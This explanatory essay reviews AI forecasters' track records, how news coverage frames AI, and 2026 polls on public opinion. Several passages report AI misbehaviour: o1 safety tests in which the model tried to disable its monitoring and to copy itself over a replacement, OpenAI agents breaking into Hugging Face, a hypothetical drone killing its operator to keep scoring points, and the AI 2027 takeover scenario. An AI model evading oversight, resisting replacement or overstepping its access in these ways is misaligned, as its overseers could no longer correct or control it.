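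Zitron had a stronger case when he objected, in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that Anthropic did not say how much of its revenue came from which customers. At the time, outsiders had to rely mostly on press reports. The company's filing later addressed much of this objection, but OpenAI has published nothing similar.

The Nation (2025) reported that Piper's magazine started with $4 million from investors including Dustin Moskovitz, who is also the largest funder of work on AI risk. But anyone can check her comparison by reading Zitron's two articles.

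### Zitron's replies

When Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions, he replied that he had learned a lot in two years. Nick Heer, who recounts this in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, was unimpressed because Luu had found misses as late as November 2025. In the same interview, Zitron estimated that language models would be "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry" without the financial manoeuvres around them. OpenAI and Anthropic already take in several times that, but Zitron can discount any revenue he considers artificial, so his estimate is very hard to test.

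In August 2026, Zitron (2026) conceded in *The AI Hater's Manifesto* that language models can do more than they used to and are useful for small pieces of work. He had used one to fix a problem with his son's Minecraft add-on in half an hour. He considered their cost inexcusable. Asked what they might do in another year, he answered "the same thing, I guess?" Within three months, AI systems had settled two major open problems in computer science.

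In the summer of 2025, Zitron set out what would have to happen for the AI bubble to burst. In *AI Bubble 2027*, he avoided a strict timeline but said he was describing what could happen over the next 18 months, or until early 2027.

| Condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's growth slows | Its shares lost almost half their value in the autumn, though that is a fall in price rather than in sales |
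| Investors' money runs short | OpenAI announced a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, and Anthropic raised almost as much that autumn |
| OpenAI or Anthropic collapses, and neither can easily go public | Both survive, and Anthropic has listed its shares |
| A big technology company ends its heavy spending on AI | Their combined spending rose sharply in 2026 |
| CoreWeave fails | It is still trading |

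This is a better forecast than "the bubble is about to burst" because readers can check each part of it. Most of his forecast has been wrong so far.

Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, complained in November that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". That is often true for investors, who can run out of money before the crash they bet on. But for a reader who wants to know whether the industry is sound, a crash in 2027 would still support much of what he has written about its finances, though not his 2024 claim that the models could hardly improve. He still expects a crash, and on 1 December he published another long article about it, *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (2026).

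Others who expect a crash have conceded more. In *The Token Bill Cometh Due*, Horne counts himself among those who call AI a bubble. He says they thought they were winning the argument at the end of 2025 but then had to "eat some crow", partly because of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers.

### Gary Marcus's dated forecasts

Marcus has a better record than Zitron, mostly because he predicted slow progress rather than sudden collapse. In March 2024 he predicted that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models about as good as GPT-4 but no huge advance, and that GPT-5 would either not appear or disappoint. He also expected price wars, modest profits and no reliable way to stop models from making up facts.

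Most of these predictions held up. Several companies caught up with GPT-4, prices fell and GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025. The prediction of "no huge advance" held up less well. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and much of the later progress in mathematics and programming came from that kind of training. People who looked only at chatbots' everyday answers could easily have missed its importance.

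For 2025, he predicted that nobody would build human-level AI, that AI would replace less than 10 percent of the workforce, and that agents would get enormous publicity but remain unreliable outside narrow uses. These predictions were also mostly right, although one of those narrow uses, programming, turned out to be very large. Many people who expect rapid progress would have agreed with the first two, so he deserves less credit for those than for a forecast the two sides disagreed about.

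He was less accurate about when a crash would come. In August 2024, as technology shares were falling, he wrote that the generative AI bubble might be about to collapse. More than two years later, people still disagree about whether the collapse has begun.

The best test of Marcus's predictions is still open. In December 2024, he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who predicted that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if Marcus wins. Brundage's forecast is the bolder one, because the bet makes sense for him only if he is more than 91 percent sure that AI will succeed (20,000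 ÷ 22,000), while Marcus needs only to think the chance is lower than that.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the best-known detailed forecast from AI risk advocates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three others. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI becomes better than any human programmer in early 2027. The AI then takes over AI research, and by the end of that year it far exceeds people at everything. In one of its two endings, the AI kills almost everyone a few years later.

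Zitron called *AI 2027* "fan fiction" and its authors cowards for using an invented company instead of naming a real one. But *AI 2027* gave dates and numbers for its predictions, more so than his own piece on 2027 did.

AI 2027 made predictions for 2025 that its authors graded early in 2026. They found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the pace in the scenario, while most of their descriptions of events were on course. If that pace continued, the events the scenario places in December 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. The grade may be generous because they marked their own work, but few forecasters on either side have published a grade showing they were off by about a third.

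Kokotajlo and his colleagues had also changed their forecasts. His own best guess for the arrival of such AI was already 2028 when the story came out. By the end of 2025 they had moved their estimates for fully automated programming several years later, and in the spring of 2026 they moved them earlier again, though by less. Forecasters who never revised would be ignoring new evidence, though critics sometimes treat revisions like these as an embarrassment. Readers can still fairly judge forecasters by both the old date and the new one.

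The story's predictions have had mixed results. It predicted that the stock market would rise 30 percent in 2026, with Nvidia among the leaders, but in early December the Nasdaq was up only a few percent for the year and Nvidia had just had a terrible autumn. The story also has OpenBrain's safety team finding in January 2027 that the company's model could hack into other computers and copy itself there if it escaped. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face by August 2026, though not to copy themselves.

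The authors never claimed that everything in the story would happen, and it is unlikely to. If ten independent steps each have an 80 percent chance, all ten will happen only about 11 percent of the time. Vivid details can make a story's outcome seem more likely, even though each one makes the whole story less likely.

### Amodei, Hinton and other insiders

In March 2025 Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, an unsigned compilation, counts the 90 percent forecast as a miss, which it clearly was for the world's programmers as a whole. That October Amodei said the forecast had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

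He had not said whose code he meant. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he was right about the direction and, at his own company, not far off on the date. But programmers also decide what to build, check the code and fix it, so AI's share of the code doesn't show how much of their work it does. Someone who heard "90 percent" might have taken it to mean that nine in ten programmers would be out of a job by that autumn.

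In 2016, before he began to warn about AI, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton has since admitted that he spoke too broadly and got the timing wrong.

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks such errors are typical. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they wrote in September, but argues that people in the industry predict its future less well than outsiders do. He cites Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which astonishes drug developers. He adds that when CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon talked about the break-in at Hugging Face, which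 newspapers had already reported.

Ball is right that Coxon's job added nothing to that answer, and that knowing how to train a model doesn't make anyone an expert on clinical trials. But a handful of bad forecasts can't establish his wider claim, which requires comparing insiders with other people on the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that allows such a comparison. It asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other subjects, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave 2.3 percent on average, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups did badly, but the specialists did slightly better, with a Brier score of about 0.84 against the superforecasters' 0.95.

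Keenable lists 44 predictions by 30 people since 1950 that missed their deadlines, including six by Elon Musk and three by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The list includes only misses, so it cannot show how often these people were right. OpenAI's fear in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release also proved largely unfounded.

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, concludes from failures like these that the safest bet is that tomorrow will be much like today. He argues that people have always believed they lived at the turning point of history. He recalls the Human Genome Project, which was supposed to transform medicine but at first changed little.

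Predicting no change is a sensible starting point, but someone who always does so will be right most of the time and miss every great change. The Brier score, where lower is better, barely penalizes this. If a revolution comes in one decade out of 20, a person who always gives it no chance averages 0.05, and one who always gives it a 5 percent chance averages 0.0475. The practical difference for a government that had prepared for the revolution would be much larger.

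### Why nobody can score forecasts of extinction

Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction in the next decade at 10 percent, as Hubinger roughly did, and another puts it at zero. If everyone is still alive in ten years, the first person's squared error is 0.01 and the second's is 0. But the first person also gave survival a 90 percent chance, so the outcome favours the second by only 1 to 0.9. A reader who began with no preference between them should then be about 53 percent confident in the second. If both gave the same estimates for every decade, it would take about 22 decades of survival for the evidence to favour the second by ten to one.

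If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to acknowledge that the people who predicted it were right. Evidence against their prediction can build up only very slowly, as years pass without it happening.

Ball objects that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number, which seemed to be "plucked out of thin air". A probability can be useful without a calculation behind it. Good forecasters give many such numbers about elections and wars, and we can check whether the things they call 10 percent likely happen about a tenth of the time. But nobody can build such a record on extinction. The 2022 tournament does not help much in judging these estimates either, because people who did well on its short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

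Researchers can check predictions about the steps that would lead to AI taking control from people. AI would presumably first have to do long tasks unaided, automate much of AI research and evade human supervision. Those who warn of this risk can predict when each step will happen, as *AI 2027* did, and they should become less confident if the dates keep passing without the steps happening.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts, which gives forecasters who turn out wrong an excuse that is hard to check. Luu discusses the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. Luu expected him to claim that his warnings had helped avert famine, but Ehrlich said in 2015 that his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". AI risk advocates would be more convincing if they said in advance which events would change their minds.

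### How far to trust the next claim

A poor record is a reason to give little weight to someone's bare opinion, but it matters much less when the person supplies evidence that others can check. When Zitron says a company is doomed, his mistake about Meta is a reason for doubt, but if he cites a loan that falls due next year, readers can check whether it exists. His errors don't make AI companies good investments, and Amodei's don't mean that progress has stopped. Luu says that pointing to overexcited futurists is no defence of Zitron, whose predictions would be just as wrong if those futurists had never existed.

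People also tend to review their opponents' records. In one exchange on the forum Hacker News, two users each chose examples that suited their own side. One, called simianwords, collected Zitron's statements from 2024 to show how badly they had aged, including his claim that AI video would not get "truly fixed just by waiting a year". The other replied that "fixed" meant becoming a viable business, and that OpenAI's video app, Sora, had closed. The same user recalled a joke that for two or three years AI had been six months away from taking every office job.

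Even a fair review of past predictions starts from a biased sample, because boldness makes people famous. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who observes that commentators win followers by sounding certain, and that nobody gets invited on television to say the market could go either way. The best-known commentators on both sides are therefore likely to be overconfident, and their failed predictions are weak evidence about the less outspoken people who share their views.

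Luu took the names for his earlier review of futurists from a list on Wikipedia to avoid picking people who would look bad. A fair comparison of the two sides in the AI debate would also fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. Some such questions already exist. The 18 months that Zitron described end in early 2027, and Marcus and Brundage settle their bet at the end of that year, by which time AI is supposed to have far surpassed humans in Kokotajlo's story.

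## How news coverage frames the dispute

Most people learn about AI forecasts, safety tests and company losses from news stories, and journalists have to leave out most of the facts. A story's frame is the choice of what to stress, whom to quote and what comparisons to make. It suggests how to understand an event, and it can mislead readers even if every sentence in the story is true.

### One product launch, two stories

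On 5 December 2024 OpenAI began selling a $200-a-month subscription that included o1 pro, its most powerful reasoning model at the time. It also published the results of safety tests on o1, which Casey Newton quoted in his technology newsletter, Platformer. The testers had let o1 pursue a goal with few limits on how. When they made it appear that someone was monitoring o1 and would shut it down, it tried to disable the monitoring 5 percent of the time. When it found memos about a new model that would replace it, it tried to copy itself elsewhere and overwrite the new model in 2 percent of cases.

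A journalist could make this a story about a bubble or a story about danger. The headlines in the table are only illustrations.

| Choice | A story about a bubble | A story about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Which event to pick | The price | The attempts to disable the monitoring |
| Whom to quote | An analyst who follows OpenAI's losses | A safety researcher |
| What to compare it with | NFTs | Nuclear weapons |
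| What to put in the headline | "Still losing money, OpenAI asks users for $200 a month" | "OpenAI's new model tried to switch off its overseers" |

The first choice largely determines the others. A reporter writing about the price will call someone who understands company finances, who will probably suggest a financial comparison. The editor then takes the headline from the story.

Both headlines are accurate, but readers of the first story would not learn that many people might gladly pay $200 for help with programming or mathematics, as Newton expected. Readers of the second might not learn that o1 left the monitoring alone 95 percent of the time, in a test that gave it every chance to misbehave. In its own livestream, OpenAI presented the new model simply as faster and more accurate than the last one.

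Newton chose the tests, but added that they were "probably no reason to panic". He feared that people who thought AI was a scam would notice only the price.

### A drone attack that never happened

In June 2023, news outlets reported that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation. Castor and Gerard traced the story to a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in late May. According to the society's write-up, Hamilton described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes ordered it to hold fire, which deprived it of points, so it killed the operator.

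Vice's headline included the words "Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator". The operator in the story was part of a simulation, so nobody had died, and the simulation had never taken place. The Air Force denied running one, and the society added a note explaining that Hamilton had described a thought experiment as if a team had carried it out. Edouard Harris, who works on AI safety and knew the people behind the scenario, said nobody had trained a model for it. By 3 June, two days after the story appeared, Vice had added three corrections and changed the headline.

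The reporters picked one anecdote from a conference and relied on one officer, whose rank and job made him believable. Castor and Gerard also blame an article that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in *Time* that March, which they think prepared journalists for this kind of story. That is plausible, though films had made killer robots familiar long before.

The problem Hamilton described is real. AI systems sometimes score points in ways their designers did not intend, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. But Vice's first headline presented Hamilton's made-up example as evidence that the problem had occurred, when it could only explain the problem.

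### Dismissals that went too far in 2025

METR's first trial of programmers, from 2025, is a good example of a sound study being applied too broadly. AI slowed the participants down, but they were experts working on familiar software with the tools of early 2025. Critics such as Scherer still cited the trial as evidence about AI in general.

The magazine *n+1* went further that autumn and predicted, in a line Kagan-Kans quotes, that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". He points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released three much more useful models within weeks. GPT-5 had disappointed many people, but one product is weak evidence of a lasting halt. A year later AI systems were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

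Vice had to correct its story quickly because the Air Force could deny a specific event. When a magazine predicts that progress "will stall", nobody can yet show that it is wrong, and editors rarely go back to correct predictions. METR has published new results, but the articles that cited the old ones are still online.

### What researchers have found in AI news

In a content analysis, researchers collect a sample of articles, write rules for classifying them and count how many fall into each category. This guards against picking only the examples that suit an argument, though the results still depend on the sample and the rules.

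In 2018 the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, found that British coverage of AI was led by industry. Its later overview, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 studies from various countries, most of which found largely positive coverage with an economic slant. In it, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who was the institute's director, concludes that coverage "tends to be led by industry sources" and often repeats their claims without checking them. Much of the research he drew on covers the years before ChatGPT, so these findings mostly describe past coverage.

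*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers the same early period but reaches a different conclusion. It analyses 208 articles about AI that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent. Few articles made grand promises, and more complained that AI had fallen short of earlier ones. Only a handful mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

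The tone varied a great deal with the people quoted:

| Whom the article quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as having a stake if they were describing their own inventions. The figures do not prove that the sources caused the tone, because a reporter planning a positive article about a gadget may call only its maker. Some journalists also supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, drawbacks predominated in 38 percent of those in the *New York Times* but only 7 percent of those in the *Wall Street Journal*.

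*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), a larger study, analysed 8,924 AI articles from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. (Andrew Piper, of McGill University, is not the journalist who writes for The Argument.) The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024, so the study extends well past the release of ChatGPT. It used two language models to identify the moral of each article and classify its tone. The morals of North American articles were more often about risk, greed and bias, and less often about progress or cooperation.

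North American news was more negative than news from other regions, whether or not it was about AI. Piper and Pearman estimated that an AI article had a 33 percent chance of being negative in North America, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. To check whether North American journalists were especially worried about AI, they added 4,000 articles that were mainly about other subjects. The North American ones had a 41 percent chance of being negative, so the region's news was slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects.

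North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. The gap fell to 5 points when the researchers adjusted for tone, but that adjustment may remove too much, since an article that warns about AI will often be negative because of the warning. The cautionary category covers risk, ethics, regulation and harm, so it would include both a warning about extinction and a warning about dishonest AI salesmen. The study therefore can't show whether journalists have favoured AI risk advocates or hype critics.

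*Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, examined coverage of chatbots in ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to April 2024 and found that scientists and businesspeople appeared about equally often. But the publications seldom quoted anyone who gave an independent assessment of how well the technology worked, and quoting a professor does little to provide one if the professor has not tested the product.

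The business press also produces much of the coverage. In the sample for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider* supplied about a quarter of the 7,983 American articles. Their readers want to know about companies and markets, so their reporters have reason to ask whether a new model will make money.

Existential risk appears to take up less of the news coverage of AI than critics of the focus on it suggest. The *Columbia Journalism Review* collected some alarming early headlines, including one about a "scarily intelligent robot who can do your job better than you". But in news from 27 countries, existential risks were the fifth most discussed of six kinds of AI risk, well behind harm to society. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) likewise found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* wrote most often about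 social and economic effects. Existential risk's share of coverage may have risen since September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put extinction in the news.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their study, all three papers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, and often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks this served the big technology companies, because it left little room for people who want to reject the technology altogether. This framing may be so common because it suits both AI's boosters and readers who are frightened of it.

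All these samples are small compared with the total coverage. JRC (2025), a report by the European Commission's research service, counted 293,729 mainstream articles about generative AI in European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. None of the studies counted how often journalists compared AI to cryptocurrency, so anyone who says the press makes the comparison too often or too rarely is relying on remembered examples.

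### Casey Newton's two camps

Newton's December 2024 essay, in which he quoted the o1 tests, set off the fiercest argument about how to describe AI's critics. He had just attended a conference in Berkeley and noticed that people who worked on AI were frightened of it, while many critics outside the industry thought it barely worked. He called the outsiders' view "AI is fake and sucks" and the insiders' view "AI is real and dangerous", and sided with the second.

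Newton's evidence that AI was real included ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year, and uses such as restoring a patient's lost voice. For the danger, he cited Amazon's security chief, who said that attempted attacks on the company had risen from 100 million to 750 million a day within six or seven months. Newton accused the first camp of focusing on what AI did worst while developers improved what it could do at its best. He associated Gary Marcus with the belief that language models would soon fade as NFTs and DAOs (organisations that people run by voting with cryptocurrency tokens) had.

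Marcus denied this in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He expected human-level AI to arrive eventually, with language models as one tool among several. He also wanted governments to prepare at once, even if there was only a 5 percent chance that he was wrong about progress slowing. His main objection was that a stupid machine can be dangerous too, for example if an army uses an error-prone model to choose targets. Newton had admitted that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but added that Marcus's arguments were useful to people who did say so. Marcus thought it unfair to hold him responsible for other people's opinions.

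In *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, Ongweso (2024) argued that asking whether AI is "real" tells readers almost nothing about why employers are introducing it, what the money pays for or who gets hurt. He thought Newton relied on the number of users instead of examining OpenAI's finances.

In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Dave Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, described two ways a technology can do harm. It can work as intended but on a scale nobody foresaw, or institutions can come to depend on it even though it doesn't work. His example was ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that police use to locate gunfire. In 2012 the *New York Times* covered it as an advance that raised questions about privacy. In 2024 the newspaper reported on an audit that found the system wasted officers' time. The 2012 coverage raised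 concern about how powerful the system was, when readers should also have been asking whether it worked.

Karpf would also be least forgiving of wrong predictions by the most powerful people, because a billionaire's forecast can attract investment or stop a public project even if it never comes true. This is a good reason to examine Sam Altman's forecasts more closely than a blogger's, but it doesn't make the blogger's more accurate.

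Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, objected to the essay's labels and to the belief in superintelligence it expressed. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, Marx called superintelligence a myth that leads governments to regulate in ways that suit the companies.

The most useful reply came from Benjamin Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. He divided sceptics into nine groups:

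- cognitive scientists who doubt that larger language models will be enough
- neuroscientists and linguists who study how the models handle language
- artists and writers
- teachers
- scholars of technology and oppression, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender
- "neo-Luddites", such as Ed Zitron, Castor and Gerard
- the "Princeton School" of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor
- technical writers who explain how the models work and fail
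- Marcus, who fits several groups and so got one to himself

Riley asked whether most of these groups thought AI was fake or that it sucked, and he answered "Kind of" only for the neo-Luddites. When he pressed Newton to name sceptics other than Marcus who held the view, Newton named only Zitron and Gerard's site, Pivot to AI. Newton published a follow-up, *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*, and according to Karpf he still thought his division was fair.

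### What the two camps explain and what they hide

Newton had noticed a real disagreement, since some well-known critics in 2024 did think that language models had nearly stopped improving. He was right that the models would keep getting better. Marcus's second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, cited small gains between two versions of Google's Gemini and remarks by technology executives as evidence of diminishing returns. That was a reasonable reading in December 2024, but it looks much weaker after two more years of progress.

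The trouble is that each of Newton's labels answers two questions at once. Separating them leaves room for the people who objected:

| | Seriously dangerous | Not seriously dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is improving fast | Newton and many AI researchers | Boosters such as Marc Andreessen |
| Works much less well than its sellers claim | Marcus, Karpf and Bender | People who expect AI to fade away like NFTs |

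Newton's two camps are in the top left and bottom right of this table. Most of the critics who answered him belong in the bottom left, and his scheme omits boosters. Near the end of the essay, he conceded that both camps agree AI could go "really, really badly", which undermines the contrast in his labels. The labels also don't cover whether AI companies are profitable, and a company can go bankrupt selling a dangerous product that works.

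In early 2025 the journalist Max Read described a "backlash to the A.I. backlash" among columnists who he thought were oddly vague about whom they were answering. Nate Silver seemed to have two tweets in mind. Ezra Klein assured *New York Times* readers that AI was "not web3" without naming anyone who said it was. Read thought the columnists were reacting more to a dismissive mood on social media than to serious critics. He found that mood annoying too, and acknowledged that AI had become more reliable and useful.

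### Reporters who were wrong about cryptocurrency

Some critics think the journalists who promoted cryptocurrency are now making the same mistake with AI. Marx's example is Newton, who wondered in 2021 whether people who doubted cryptocurrency had simply reached an age when they no longer wanted to understand new technology. In January 2024 Newton told Chris Dixon, a cryptocurrency investor, that he deeply regretted trying to "keep an open mind" about it. He thought almost everything he had written on the subject was irrelevant at best, and at worst covered things on which people lost a lot of money. Zitron, whom Marcus quotes, adds that Newton repeated Mark Zuckerberg's promises about the metaverse, a virtual world that few people ended up visiting.

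Disconnect suggests this might keep happening because technology reporters depend on companies for interviews and early access, and pick up the companies' vocabulary. Marx cites the reporter Sam Harnett, who argued that journalists helped firms such as Uber escape scrutiny in the 2010s by describing them as start-ups in a "sharing economy".

Newton's record is a fair reason to be wary of his enthusiasm, though he deserves some credit for admitting his mistake. But he is one reporter, and nobody in this exchange counted how many journalists praised both technologies or how many doubted both. The critics who were right about cryptocurrency have also made mistakes about AI, so a good record on one is a poor guide to the other. Readers could check for themselves Newton's claim that the models were improving, unlike most promises about Web3.

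### Kagan-Kans and Mounk on denial

Dan Kagan-Kans and the political scientist Yascha Mounk make the opposite complaint, that many outlets refuse to see what AI can do. In his February 2026 essay, Kagan-Kans quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1* describing chatbots as machines that only predict words or rearrange old text. He traces the idea to the stochastic parrots paper, and thinks most people who repeat it do not realise that Bender was making a philosophical claim about meaning.

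He compares this to an old argument against climate change, that carbon dioxide is too scarce to matter because it makes up only 0.04 percent of the air. That argument ignores how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Similarly, "It only predicts the next word" describes how a model works without showing how much it can do.

Kagan-Kans also offers the explanation that researchers who expected rapid progress moved to companies, partly because they needed the computing power, while the more doubtful ones stayed at universities. Readers who trust professors and distrust companies therefore hear mainly from the doubters. He thinks this has probably made industry too optimistic and universities too sceptical.

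Kagan-Kans takes the cryptocurrency comparison seriously as a cause of the problem. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing writer who does not consider AI mere autocomplete, told him that the technology industry had lost credibility by spending the previous decade on blockchains, which seemed "completely useless" for producing anything. Kagan-Kans accepts this as a reason to distrust the companies, but not to dismiss the technology.

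Mounk finds three kinds of denial in the mainstream press: claims that AI is incompetent, that it is only a parrot, and that it will not affect the economy much. His most striking example is a *New Yorker* essay by Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" and said she had never used ChatGPT. Disgust is a fair subject for a personal essay, but someone who has never tried a chatbot is in a poor position to tell readers how well chatbots work.

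The third item on Mounk's list does not belong with the others. Economists who expect modest effects may be wrong, but businesses' results do not yet settle the matter, and Mounk himself argues that institutions will take a long time to adapt. Calling these economists "denialists" groups them with people who reject established facts. The label is also a frame, as is Kagan-Kans's comparison with climate change.

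Both writers also chose their own examples. Four magazines and some popular posts show that the autocomplete view is common on the intellectual left, but not how common it is. Both writers acknowledge that larger outlets, including the *New York Times*, have published more thoughtful work. The content analyses sampled mostly newspapers, so they cannot test a claim about small magazines and social media.

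The replies from the left were divided. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* rejected the charge and described the newsletter that had published Kagan-Kans as effective altruist. In *The Critics are Right*, Bracy agreed that progressives risked losing the political argument. *Nothing To See Here*, a newsletter about journalism, reported a similar attitude in newsrooms, where many people take it on faith that a human will always write a better article than a machine. It also gave an explanation from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thinks people see AI's progress only if they have the time and curiosity to try difficult things with it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to roast a turkey will not notice much difference from one year to the next.

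Left-wing magazines have also begun to disagree among themselves. *The Nation*, one of the four that Kagan-Kans criticised, published Futrelle's attack on "AI risk deniers" later in 2026.

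## What polls and experiments show about public opinion

Americans have become more worried about AI since 2021, and by late 2026 most thought it was developing too fast. People on every side of the debate blame stories about AI for the public's beliefs, but they disagree about whether those stories have made people too frightened, too trusting, or frightened of the wrong things. Polls can show what people think, but finding out how a story affects its readers requires an experiment.

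### American opinion in late 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

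Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. It found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

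A single poll can mislead, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five. He used only surveys that chose people at random, and left out those that let anyone sign up. More people were negative than positive in every one. Three of them show how much the questions differed:

| Poll in 2026 | Adults | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
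| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expected AI to do more harm than good | 34% expected more good than harm |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% were more concerned than excited | 9% were more excited than concerned |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society | 2% called it "extremely good" |

The other two were a Gallup survey in May and one by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in June and July. Pew has asked its question since November 2021, when concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. By June 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. Pew described AI slightly differently in 2021, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large change.

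Members of both parties worry about AI, Democrats more than Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The gap had been much smaller in a YouGov (2026) survey at the end of May, when the figures were 71 and 66 percent. Donald Trump's opposition to slowing AI down may have influenced Republicans over the summer, but the two pollsters recruit people differently, which may account for some of the change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

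People outside the United States also worry about AI's effect on work. Lippert (2026) reports in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* that a survey of 37 countries found a mix of concern and excitement about AI in general, but pessimism about its effect on jobs and economic inequality.

### How the wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac found almost four times as many people who were positive about AI as Pew did, largely because the two polls offered different answers. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 percent did. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more harm and more good, which forced many who might have taken a middle answer to choose one or the other.

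Questions about extinction vary even more. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who thinks the chance is 1 percent could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned". The magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters whether humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 27 percent thought it was (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The wording probably explains much of the gap between that figure and Quinnipiac's 73 percent, but timing and sampling may also have contributed. The Argument polled registered voters rather than all adults, and ran its poll in May and June, before the news about OpenAI's agents and Coxon's resignation.

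Only 6 percent of the same voters put AI among their two most important issues. Jain's title says that the others "don't care", which is too harsh, because a voter who lists prices and health care has no room left for AI. Still, if people believe extinction is likely but this almost never affects which issues they put first, they hold the belief rather weakly, or at least seldom think about it.

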